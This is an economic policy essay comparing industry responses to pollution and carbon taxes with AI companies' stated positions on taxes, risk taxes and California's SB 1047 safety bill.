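Sources disagree about why Congress taxed ozone-depleting chemicals. Fullerton (1996), in *Why Have Separate Environmental Taxes?*, says that Congress meant the tax to recover the profits created by the quotas, and set the rate at the expected gap between the new price and the cost of production. The Senate Finance Committee's *Revenue Reconciliation Act of 1989* (1989) doesn't mention those profits. It says the committee wanted to tax the chemicals "in proportion to the harm they cause the ozone layer", speed up the search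 for substitutes and raise money while the deficit was large.

Both accounts are probably partly right. The tax was higher on more harmful chemicals, as the committee said, but Fullerton notes that nobody based the overall rate on the damage done by a pound of CFCs. Congress also knew about the windfalls, because Hembra had described them to the Senate five months earlier.

The quotas help explain how such a heavy tax could pass. Producers got the quotas for free, and the quotas had already raised prices and given them extra profit. A tax no larger than that extra profit could therefore be collected without raising prices further or leaving companies worse off than before the quotas. Companies would still rather keep the money, but they can't easily tell the public that such a tax is ruining them or raising prices.

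Some CFC producers were also developing substitutes. Hembra reports that DuPont spent more than $30 million on CFC alternatives in 1988, and that the British company ICI was spending about $83 million. Keohane and colleagues say these two companies supported a ban on CFCs largely because they were best placed to develop substitutes. A tax on CFCs would have helped them in the same way, though that doesn't show they wanted one.

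Production soon fell below the quotas, so in Fullerton's view the tax, rather than the quotas, was now reducing the use of these chemicals. Hoerner also credits the tax with cuts well beyond those the Montreal Protocol required. Boroshok reports in *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995* that the volume subject to the main part of the tax fell from 375 million pounds in 1993 to 135 million in 1995. But a 1990 law had also set a date for ending production, and companies were switching to substitutes, so the tax was not the only cause of the decline.

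### The Superfund taxes

In 1980, Congress taxed the chemical and oil industries to pay for Superfund, a programme for cleaning up abandoned toxic waste. The chemical industry's trade association objected. Yandle reports that the original fund was $1.6 billion, with 87.5% coming from taxes on oil and 42 chemicals. Congress expanded the programme in 1986 and planned to raise about $6.7 billion in taxes over five years, according to Mahler's *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1989*.

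These taxes charged companies for buying ingredients, so at the top rate of $4.87 a ton, a manufacturer that used 100,000 tons of a chemical owed $487,000 whether it treated its waste carefully or dumped it in a river. Yandle points out that the cleanest firm paid the same rate as the worst polluter. The Tobacco Institute and a machinery trade group helped fund his research, and both had reason to dislike special taxes on particular industries, but Fullerton makes the same criticism.

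The taxes were small enough for companies to tolerate. In 1992, the oil tax was 9.7 cents on a barrel worth about $20, or roughly 0.5%. Industries could also pass on much of the cost. Fullerton estimates that US environmental taxes as a whole raised most prices by less than 1%, with the burden spread across the economy. Companies responsible for contaminated sites had more to fear from Superfund's liability rules, which could make one company pay for a whole clean-up even if it had contributed little of the waste.

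The Superfund taxes lapsed at the end of 1995. Congress didn't restore the chemical tax until 2022 and the oil tax until 2023.

### Two defeats over energy

President Clinton proposed a much broader tax in February 1993. It would have taxed fuel by its heat content, measured in British thermal units (BTUs), with an extra charge on oil. The administration hoped to raise about $70 billion over five years, mainly to reduce the deficit but also to save energy and cut pollution. The tax was a crude measure of harm, since it covered nuclear and hydroelectric power as well as coal.

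Oil companies, manufacturers and farmers campaigned against the BTU tax, a tax on the energy content of fuels that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993, and the administration granted a series of exemptions to win votes. The House of Representatives passed the tax in May by 219 votes to 213. In the Senate, Democrats had a majority of only two on the committee that handled taxes, so one Democrat, David Boren from the oil state of Oklahoma, could block it. Congress instead raised the fuel tax by 4.3 cents a gallon. House Democrats complained that they had been "BTU'd", meaning that they had taken a political risk by voting for a tax that never became law.

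The exemptions were costly in another way. Each one saved money for a particular industry and weakened the argument for making the others pay.

From July 2012, Australia charged a few hundred large emitters A$23 for each tonne of greenhouse gas, under a scheme that was due to become a permit market. The government gave industries that emitted a lot and faced foreign competition, such as aluminium and steel, free permits for up to 94.5% of the industry's average emissions. It also cut income tax and raised benefits to help households with higher bills.

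Mining and business groups still wanted the scheme repealed, and so did the opposition leader, Tony Abbott, who told voters that the "carbon tax" was raising their electricity bills. He won the 2013 election, and Parliament repealed the scheme in July 2014. Free permits had given the most exposed companies less to lose, but they couldn't prevent opposition from voters. Power companies had passed much of the cost on to customers, which reduced their own losses and gave millions of people a reason to vote against the scheme.

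### Oil companies that asked for a carbon tax

Some oil companies have publicly supported a tax on their own products. ExxonMobil endorsed a carbon tax in 2009, when Congress was considering a permit scheme instead. In 2017 ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Total backed a plan by two former US secretaries of state, James Baker and George Shultz. It proposed a matching charge on imports and a tax starting at $40 a ton, with the tax revenue going back to households in equal payments. In return, the government would drop much of its other regulation of carbon emissions and protect companies from lawsuits over their past emissions.

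A company could sincerely want that deal. If it expected lawsuits and other regulation to cost it $3 billion a year, it would gain by paying $2 billion a year in tax instead. Oil companies that also sell natural gas had another reason to support the deal, because a carbon tax falls more heavily on coal, which competes with gas in power stations. But a company that supports the whole package may still oppose the tax on its own. The plan's sponsors dropped the protection from lawsuits in 2019, and the oil companies continued to support the plan, which counts slightly in their favour, though the tax was no closer to becoming law.

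In June 2021 Unearthed, a journalism unit run by Greenpeace UK, and Channel 4 News published a secret recording of Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington who thought he was speaking to a recruiter. McCoy said that a carbon tax wasn't going to happen because politicians wouldn't propose a tax on all Americans, and that supporting one gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, replied that the comments did not represent the company's position and that it was firmly committed to carbon pricing. McCoy apologised. The group promoting the Baker-Shultz plan later suspended ExxonMobil's membership.

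McCoy was one employee trying to impress a recruiter, so his remarks don't prove what the whole company wanted. But his job was to represent ExxonMobil to Congress, and he had less reason to be diplomatic in private than Woods had in public. The recording is good evidence that at least some people at ExxonMobil valued the policy for its public relations benefits and didn't expect the company to pay the tax.

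### How to recognise sincere support

A company's support for a tax is sincere if the company would still want the tax when its own support decided the outcome. A public endorsement doesn't prove this, because endorsing a proposal that has little chance of passing costs a company little. Suppose a tax would cost a company $2 billion a year. If the company's endorsement raises the chance of the tax passing by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected cost is $2 million a year, and a better reputation could easily be worth that. If the endorsement raises the chance by 25 percentage points, the expected cost is $500 million a year. So the best time to judge a company's sincerity is when a vote is close.

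In 2018, Washington State held a referendum on a carbon fee starting at $15 a ton. BP supported carbon pricing in principle but gave about $13 million to the campaign against the fee, which voters rejected. BP said the proposal was badly designed and exempted some large polluters. Any company can find a flaw in a real proposal, so this objection proved little until BP had a chance to support a different one.

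In 2021, BP backed a state bill that capped emissions and required companies to hold permits, and the bill became law. BP would have to buy permits for the fuel it sold, which could be expensive, but refineries would get most of the permits for their own emissions free. BP was sincere in supporting carbon pricing, but on terms that suited it.

Other signs of sincerity appear before a vote. A sincere company will name a tax rate and a bill, and will say whether it would accept the tax without the favours attached. It will also spend money on the campaign and object when its trade association lobbies against the tax. ExxonMobil did pledge $1 million over two years to promote the Baker-Shultz plan, but that was tiny compared with what a $40 tax would have cost it.

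### What the cases suggest about AI

Companies mostly acted in line with their financial interests, but they opposed some charges much more successfully than others. The ozone and Superfund taxes covered industrial materials that few voters bought directly. The BTU tax and Australia's carbon price affected household energy bills, which gave companies many more allies. With so few cases, nobody can be sure that this explains why their success varied.

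The clearest exceptions to the prediction that companies will oppose a policy are those that expected it to hurt their rivals more. When the United States phased lead out of petrol in the 1980s, refiners that could remove it cheaply supported tradable permits, while small refiners went to court to stop the programme. But companies don't always work out who will gain. Keohane and colleagues cite a study which found that legislators with a paper mill in their district voted against water pollution controls whether or not the mill stood to gain on its competitors.

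None of these governments set a charge equal to the harm. Congress chose the Superfund rates to raise a target sum, and set the acid rain cap roughly where further cuts would have become much more expensive. Europe has used pollution taxes more than the United States has, but Keohane and colleagues say the rates were usually too low to reduce pollution. An AI tax equal to the full expected harm would therefore be harsher than most charges companies have fought or accepted, and would probably meet stronger resistance.

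AI most resembles the ozone case in how few companies a tax would cover. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and Hembra counted seven US producers of CFCs and halons. A small group is easy to tax, but it can also organise easily against a tax. A tax on AI risk would be less visible to households than an energy tax. However, the ozone tax was easier to pass because it took back a windfall that quotas had given producers, and no quota on dangerous AI has given developers a similar windfall.

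AI risk would be much harder to measure. Monitors in power stations' chimneys recorded sulphur dioxide continuously, and the Montreal Protocol supplied agreed figures for how much ozone each chemical destroyed. The danger from an AI model has to be forecast, and experts disagree about it. A developer could therefore endorse a risk tax in principle and then argue that its own models carried almost no risk. If officials taxed computing power to avoid that argument, they would be repeating the Superfund approach, which charged careful and careless companies the same rate.

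AI work is also easier to move than a power station. A developer could train a model in a country without the tax and sell access to it from there, which makes a threat to leave more believable. Congress faced a similar problem with CFCs, so it also taxed imported goods that contained CFCs or were made with them. Boroshok describes how the tax authority published a table of the amount of CFCs it assumed for each product, and importers could pay less by proving that less had been used. A country could tax the use of foreign AI models in a similar way, but it would need to estimate how dangerous each model is, and a company abroad would hold most of the evidence.

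## What have AI companies said and done about taxes?

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, have said governments should tax their industry more. They want the revenue used to spread the wealth that AI creates, or to support people who lose their jobs to it. To reduce the danger from AI, Anthropic proposes tests and inspections instead of a tax. Lawmakers had proposed several AI taxes by late 2026, but the main ones would be based on a company's size, sales or electricity use rather than on the risk its AI poses.

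### The proposals they face

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in stock to a public fund. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, which includes data centres and advanced robotics as well as models. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

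The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. Under the tax, a company worth $400 billion would owe $200 billion in stock regardless of how safe its models were. Sanders addresses danger separately, through a seven-member commission that would vote the public's shares and could block decisions that hurt people.

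Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked to meet Sanders soon after the senator announced the plan. According to *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026), Altman told him that he also wanted the public to own part of the AI companies and would help promote the general idea, but that he couldn't support a 50% stake. Sanders's staff said the 50% mattered because it would give the public power over decisions, and that Altman hadn't committed to any of their main points. Altman's agreement in principle leaves the size of the public's stake open, since it could mean 1% or 49%.

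He also risked little by objecting, because the bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Munis (2026) considered it unlikely to become law in *Make AI work for ordinary people*. President Trump has also suggested a public stake, without saying how large. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax".

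Public ownership could make a risk tax less attractive to the government. If the government owned half of an AI company and taxed that company $1 billion for the risk it created, the public would bear $500 million of the cost through its shares. Leddy quotes a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warns that a government can't regulate a company neutrally while owning part of it.

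Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from AI companies to help workers and pay for infrastructure. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Kelly says the contribution could be a tax and he has had a "number of conversations" with AI companies about the options, but he wouldn't describe the alternatives. *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu's critique of AI taxes for the Tax Foundation, lists taxes on the industry's profits or revenues among the options in Kelly's plan.

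Companies that lose money have a strong reason to prefer a tax on profits to a tax on revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. A 3% tax on all that revenue would have cost xAI $96 million, while a tax on profits would have cost it nothing.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax on data centres' energy use, which Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) describe in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* as a fee on the electricity used by large centres. They point out that utility companies don't measure the power that some centres generate for themselves. Virginia's legislators have already approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

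Of these proposals, the electricity taxes come closest to charging for harm, because data centres can raise other people's bills. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI companies should pay to absorb these increases and that Anthropic has pledged to do so. He doesn't ask the government to make the payment compulsory, and without a requirement a company can withdraw its pledge or decline to make one.

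Other politicians want to tax tokens. While running for governor of California, Tom Steyer proposed a tax of "a fraction of a cent" on each unit of data that large AI companies process, but didn't specify the fraction. Mallory McMorrow, a state senator in Michigan, would tax commercial uses of AI to pay for apprenticeships, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

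### OpenAI

In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed taxing companies and land and distributing the proceeds to every adult citizen each year through an American Equity Fund. He expected AI to shift wealth from workers to the owners of companies and land. According to minami's *Summary* of the essay, companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares each year, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in dollars.

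Under this tax, a company worth $1 trillion would hand over $25 billion in shares in the first year. If the fund kept all the shares it received, it would own half the company after about 27 years, the stake Sanders wants immediately. A risk tax could be much cheaper. For example, a company would owe $1 billion a year for a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion loss.

Altman's proposal is therefore evidence against the idea that AI executives reject every tax that would cost their companies a lot. But the American Equity Fund would be easier for OpenAI to accept than a risk tax of the same size. OpenAI's competitors would pay at the same rate, and releasing a more dangerous model wouldn't increase a company's bill unless it also made the company more valuable. Companies could also pay in shares instead of cash. And Congress wasn't about to pass the tax in 2021, so Altman could endorse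 it with little risk that OpenAI would soon have to pay it.

In April 2026, OpenAI returned to the subject in a policy paper that Faivre and Cen see as a revival of the American Equity Fund. Under its proposals, AI companies would help start a public wealth fund, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI also suggests that governments could raise taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the richest people, tax "sustained AI-driven returns", and explore taxes on automated labour. The passage gives no rates. OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on its web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

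Most of these taxes would cost OpenAI little for now. Fortune reported that the company expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, so it would owe nothing under a higher corporate income tax. A tax on sustained returns would presumably apply only once OpenAI earned such returns. Its shareholders, including many employees, would pay the higher capital gains tax when they sold their shares. A tax on automated labour could hurt the company sooner, because customers who had to pay it might buy less AI.

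### Anthropic

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that perhaps 3% of what customers pay to use AI models could go to the government, and he admitted that this wasn't in his economic interest. His suggestion is better evidence of sincerity than a general call for higher taxes, because he named a rate and his company, Anthropic, would have owed the tax while it was still losing money.

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, a list of economic policies that outside researchers had suggested. In it, Lockwood and Korinek, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, suggested studying a tax on tokens sold to end users while people still account for most consumption in the economy. They argued that taxes on computing power and other hardware might work better if AI systems became major consumers.

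Korinek and Lockwood explain the order in their Brookings article. They want to raise revenue with as little effect on AI development as possible. A tax on the final customer's purchase doesn't discourage companies from investing in AI, but a tax on the underlying equipment does. Someone who thinks training large models is dangerous might want to slow development, and would therefore tax the equipment first.

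Anthropic wrote that such taxes "deserve serious study" even though they would reduce its revenue and profits, but said the ideas on the list weren't necessarily its own positions. Another idea on the list was a programme to help workers displaced by automation, which might begin at about $700 million a year. If the programme had to grow, taxes on the AI revenues of very valuable companies could pay for it.

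In January 2026 Amodei published another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he called for a progressive tax system (Fortune, 2026). Roll Call quotes his argument that the extreme inequality he predicts would "justify a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds". He also argued that billionaires should support a good version of the tax out of self-interest, because they would otherwise get "a bad version designed by a mob".

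The second argument makes it harder to judge whether a company sincerely supports a tax, because a company that expects a harsh tax can save money by supporting a mild one. AI companies have some reason to expect harsh taxes. In an October 2026 poll cited by Ramzanali, 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

Anthropic (2026) set out its own position in June, in an *Economic Policy Framework* with three tiers based mainly on the unemployment rate:

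| Tier | Unemployment | Main tax and income measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, tax credits for employers who retain workers |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments to people who have used up their benefits |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Possible new taxes, universal basic income, public funds with stakes in AI |

New taxes on AI companies appear only in the third tier. The possibilities Anthropic lists there include taxes on AI use (based on tokens, computing power or revenue), higher capital gains taxes, and taxes on consumption and the digital sector. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that tier, but is "ready and willing to pay our fair share".

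Unemployment could have to rise a long way to reach the third tier. Anthropic doesn't give a number for "historical peaks", but US unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933. In the interview where he suggested the 3% tax, Amodei warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. If Anthropic means the 1933 peak, even 20% unemployment wouldn't trigger the new taxes.

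The main tax measure in the first tier is a tax cut for employers that adopt AI but keep their workers and move them to substantially different jobs, so some of the money would go to Anthropic's customers. Anthropic does suggest putting shares in AI companies into the investment accounts, which could cost it a lot. But it doesn't say whether the companies would donate the shares, sell them or owe them as a tax.

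Amodei made the same kind of offer in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he published alongside the framework. He writes that if AI greatly and permanently reduces the demand for workers, governments could fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, but he gives no rates. Anthropic also committed $200 million to a research fund, according to Fortune (2026), but the commitment was voluntary, so Anthropic chose the amount.

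Anthropic has become less specific about taxes since Amodei suggested a 3% tax. Over the same period, AI taxes moved closer to becoming law, and by June 2026 Fortune was reporting that the company was on course for its first profitable quarter. One would expect this timing if Anthropic were protecting its interests. But an official policy document usually commits a company to more than an interview remark does, so Anthropic also had an ordinary reason to be cautious.

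### Tax breaks

Musk has called for the government to send everyone a universal income in response to job losses from AI. His proposal doesn't specify who would pay, so it doesn't commit xAI to anything. The taxes the largest technology companies have paid and the tax policies they have asked for are better evidence of their positions than general statements like this.

Five AI companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, according to Ramzanali: Microsoft got $18.7 billion, Alphabet $18.4 billion, Amazon $17.4 billion, Meta $13.7 billion and Nvidia $6.8 billion. States also exempt data centre equipment from sales tax and reduce data centres' property taxes.

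Accepting a tax break doesn't prove that a company opposes higher taxes. A company that refused a break its competitors accepted would be at a disadvantage, so an executive could reasonably claim the break and still want the government to abolish it for everyone. Asking for a new break or trying to stop a new tax is stronger evidence of opposition.

Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, exempted their equipment from its sales tax. At the basic rate of 5.3%, this saved companies $53 million on every $1 billion they spent on servers. The state legislature's audit commission estimated the total savings at about $930 million in the 2023 fiscal year. That year Amazon announced plans to invest $35 billion in Virginia data centres by 2040, and legislators agreed to extend the exemption, then due to end in 2035, for companies investing on that scale. The Data Center Coalition,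 the industry's trade association, has argued for keeping such exemptions. Its members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Cappelletti and Kim report that Ohio and Virginia have moved to review their incentives for data centres, as residents complain about the electricity and water the centres use. A federal bill from Senator Mark Warner would make the most generous deductions for data centres depend on environmental and energy-efficient design, according to Wamhoff and colleagues. The bill would give companies a reason to use less power, but not to build safer models.

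In an October 2025 letter, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% federal tax credit for semiconductor factories to AI data centres. On $10 billion of eligible construction, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion. Companies that owe no income tax can receive the credit as a cash payment, so it could help loss-making developers and the partners who build for them.

Six months later, OpenAI published its suggestions for higher taxes. The two positions are compatible, because a company can want help with construction now and be willing to pay more once it makes a profit. But together they would bring OpenAI money early and delay its payments, as one would expect from its financial interest.

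Trade associations have opposed new taxes more directly than executives have. After Maryland passed a tax on digital advertising revenue in 2021, groups whose members included Amazon, Facebook and Google sued to stop it. The case is only indirect evidence about AI because it concerned advertising, but some of the groups' members are now among the largest investors in AI.

### Taxes on gains and taxes on danger

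The taxes that Altman and Amodei have supported would all take a share of what AI earns, so making its models less dangerous would not in itself lower a developer's tax bill. The best available evidence of how a company might respond to a tax on risk is what other measures it proposes for dealing with that risk.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its policy proposals with the same title as Amodei's essay, asks the US government to make developers test their most powerful models, publish the results, submit to independent evaluation and protect the models from theft. The rules would cover four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

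Companies that broke the rules would pay penalties based on their global annual revenue, with higher penalties for repeated violations. These penalties could be very large, but they aren't a risk tax, because a developer that followed every rule would owe nothing for the risk that remained.

That choice is consistent with the prediction that companies prefer safety rules to a tax. Anthropic has also been vague about taxes while backing specific safety laws. Amodei names three that it supported, in California, New York and Illinois, but names no tax bill. One innocent explanation is that state legislatures were close to passing the safety laws, whereas most AI tax proposals still lacked detail.

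However, a ban on a valuable model could cost Anthropic more than a risk tax on the same model, so the company isn't simply asking for the cheapest policy. Amodei compares the most powerful models to aircraft, which regulators can ground, and someone who accepts that comparison could prefer a ban to a tax for safety reasons. Anthropic's support for rules also doesn't show that it has considered and rejected a risk tax.

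The company does discuss the economic idea behind such a tax. Its October 2025 list suggests that governments might consider taxing automation to offset "negative externalities" for workers who lose their jobs, but it doesn't extend the argument to people who might die in an accident or an attack. The OpenAI paper, as The Next Web describes it, also addresses danger separately from taxes, by proposing plans to contain AI systems that escape human control.

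Anthropic neither endorses a risk tax nor argues against one in its list of economic policies, its *Economic Policy Framework* or its summary of its safety proposals, and Amodei does neither in his June essay. A company could have stated a view elsewhere, but these are obvious places for one. Opposition to a risk tax is therefore still a prediction. Amodei's 3% suggestion is a reason not to be too confident in it, because his company would have had to pay the charge while it was still losing money.

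## Why do AI companies disagree about safety regulation?

A safety rule can cost one AI company money and help its competitor. The effect depends on the company's size, on whether it publishes its models, and on whether it already takes the precautions the rule requires. These differences explain much of what companies have said about recent safety laws, but not why OpenAI and Anthropic, whose businesses are very similar, took opposite sides on the most disputed bill.

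### Raising rivals' costs

Suppose a new rule makes every AI developer spend $20 million a year on safety staff, tests and lawyers. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. If the smaller company had been making $10 million a year in profit, it would now lose $10 million a year and might have to close.

The larger company also pays $20 million, so it gains only if it wins enough of its rivals' customers. Suppose ten of the smaller companies close, and their customers had been spending a total of $1 billion a year. If the larger company wins a tenth of that business and keeps 30 cents of each dollar as profit, it makes $30 million and comes out $10 million ahead. If it wins only a twentieth, it makes $15 million and would have been better off without the rule.

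Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare it with selling at a loss until competitors close. A company that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to lose money first, and it can gain even if every rival survives, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the price goes up. Salop and Scheffman point out that a compulsory product standard may shut out rivals and cost a dominant company almost nothing.

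In their model, one large company competes with many small ones. If the large company keeps its output the same, the price rises by this amount:

price rise = c ÷ (1 + d ÷ (r × s))

Here c is the increase in the small companies' cost of supplying one more unit, and r is their share of the market. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy d% less and the small companies supply s% more. If c is $4, d is 1, r is 40% and s is 2.5, the price rises by $2. The large company therefore profits from the rule if its own average cost goes up by less than $2 a unit.

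A requirement to monitor every request to a model could work like this, because it makes each request more expensive to serve. But a fixed cost of $20 million doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so it helps the large company only by driving competitors out or discouraging new ones. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, note that economists had traditionally concentrated on costs that vary with output.

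Lawmakers can prevent most of the damage to small companies by exempting them. California's current AI safety law applies its main duties to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. A $20 million cost would be at most 4% of such a company's revenue, and no start-up would have to pay it.

Small companies would owe little under a risk tax unless their models were very dangerous, so large companies could not easily use the tax to hold them back. A large company that supports an expensive testing rule for commercial reasons therefore has no similar reason to support the tax.

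### How pollution rules affected small plants

Economists have measured this effect in manufacturing. In *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, Pashigian compared the 20 US industries that spent the most on pollution control, relative to their output, with the 20 that spent the least, before and after Congress passed major clean air and water laws in 1970 and 1972. The result was hard to predict because large plants might comply more cheaply, but inspectors might check small plants less often.

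In the industries with high pollution costs, small plants' market share grew from 25% in 1958 to 30.2% in 1972, then fell back to 25% by 1977. Between 1972 and 1977, small plants gained market share in the industries with low pollution costs. The number of plants in the high-cost industries fell by 5.9%, even though those industries were growing faster than manufacturing as a whole.

Energy prices and new workplace safety rules might also have affected small plants, so Pashigian allowed for both, and for market growth. He estimated that without environmental regulation, small plants would have had about 32% of the market in 1977. Regulation therefore shifted about seven percentage points of the market from small plants to medium and large ones.

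Pashigian left open whether the surviving plants earned higher returns and whether any of their owners had foreseen the effect, so the results don't show that the owners of large plants wanted the rules or became richer because of them. The rules were also expensive. The high-cost industries spent an average of 4.67% of their value added (sales minus purchased materials) on pollution control, and the standards were stricter for new plants than for old ones. An AI law that required only published safety plans would probably have a much smaller effect.

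### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators how to avoid waste. He found that many of them already understood economics, and that some industry representatives feared he would get expensive rules removed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws close their competitors.

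The Baptists and the bootleggers don't have to cooperate. A politician can vote for the law on the Baptists' moral grounds and still please the bootleggers. Regulators like the law because it is simple to enforce. The bootleggers' profits don't prove the Baptists wrong about alcohol, just as an AI company's profits from a safety law wouldn't prove that the danger was imaginary.

But commercial supporters can make a rule worse. In *Rent Seeking Behind the Green Curtain*, Adler gives the example of US limits on sulphur pollution. Under the original limits, power companies could comply by burning low-sulphur coal from western states. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal then campaigned for a rule requiring new power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal, and Congress agreed in 1977.

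Power companies no longer had a reason to pay for western coal, and they kept old power stations running longer because only new ones needed scrubbers. Sulphur emissions rose in some regions. Adler worked for a think tank that campaigns against regulation, but his account of the politics relies on *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, who wanted cleaner air at a lower cost.

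### What each kind of company should want

If companies cared only about money, one would expect them to take roughly these positions:

| Kind of company | What it has most to fear | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developer | Blocked releases and large damages | Accept rules close to its current practice, resist liability |
| Open-weight developer | Responsibility for copies it can't recall | Oppose liability for what others do with its models |
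| Chip maker | Fewer or smaller training runs | Oppose limits on computing, care little about reporting rules |
| Cloud provider | Having to investigate customers | Oppose that duty |
| Venture investor | Limits on the few start-ups that become very large | Oppose even rules that exempt small companies |
| Start-up | Fixed costs and the loss of free models | Oppose, unless the duties fall on its suppliers |

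A closed-model developer keeps its model on computers it controls and sells access to it, so it can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. An open-weight developer publishes its model's parameters, and anyone can then copy, alter and run the model. If a law required developers to be able to shut down every copy of their models, a closed-model developer could comply at little cost, but an open-weight developer would be unable to comply.

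Venture investors could oppose a safety law even if none of their companies had to comply with it yet. A fund that owns parts of 100 start-ups may make most of its money from two or three that become enormous. Those few would outgrow an exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue, even if the exemption protected the other 97 or so.

Cloud providers have interests that may conflict. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power, build their own models and have invested in Anthropic, OpenAI or both. A rule that helps a company they own shares in might also reduce their cloud sales.

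### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, tested these predictions. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

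Meta, which published the parameters of its Llama models, took the position the table predicts. In a letter, it complained of “disproportionate obligations on model developers” because developers could be held responsible for how other people used their technology, according to Government Technology's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Meta also objected to “unrealistic obligations on open source providers” in the same letter.

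Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's general goals but shared the concern about open-source developers. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group and a non-profit foundation owns Mozilla, so this argument didn't come only from companies protecting their profits.

Start-ups had a stake in Meta's position because many of them use open-weight models. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, critics worried that liability would discourage Meta from publishing future models, and many start-ups couldn't afford to train their own. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs an AI institute at Stanford, told Bloomberg Law for *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* that the bill “might protect the Big Tech”. Her institute received money from Google and IBM, so she was criticising a bill she thought could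 help some of its donors. But she was also starting an AI company with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies. It made the argument about raising rivals' costs, warning that large software companies have “armies of lawyers” while start-ups must hire expensive outside counsel. It also claimed that even early-stage start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, so the bill's threshold wouldn't protect them.

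Its evidence for that claim was weak. It pointed out that several start-ups had raised more than $100 million, but the bill counted the cost of training a single model. A start-up that raised $150 million and spent $40 million on its largest model would have been exempt. The firm had a better argument about fine-tuning (training an existing model further). At the time, the bill covered some fine-tuned models regardless of their cost. Later that month, legislators exempted developers who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

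Cloud providers faced a duty to collect information about customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, joined other industry groups in objecting to “questionable requirements” on operators of computing clusters.

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote letters about the bill on the same day, 21 August 2024. OpenAI (2024) opposed it, arguing that risks such as biological weapons are a matter of national security, that federal agencies have more expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits “likely outweigh its costs”, although it wasn't certain. It agreed that the federal government might be the better regulator in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

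The theory of raising rivals' costs would predict that OpenAI would support the bill and Anthropic would oppose it, because OpenAI had much more revenue and could have borne a fixed cost more easily. Both companies sold access to closed models and had already adopted safety plans of the kind the bill required, so their type of business can't explain why they disagreed.

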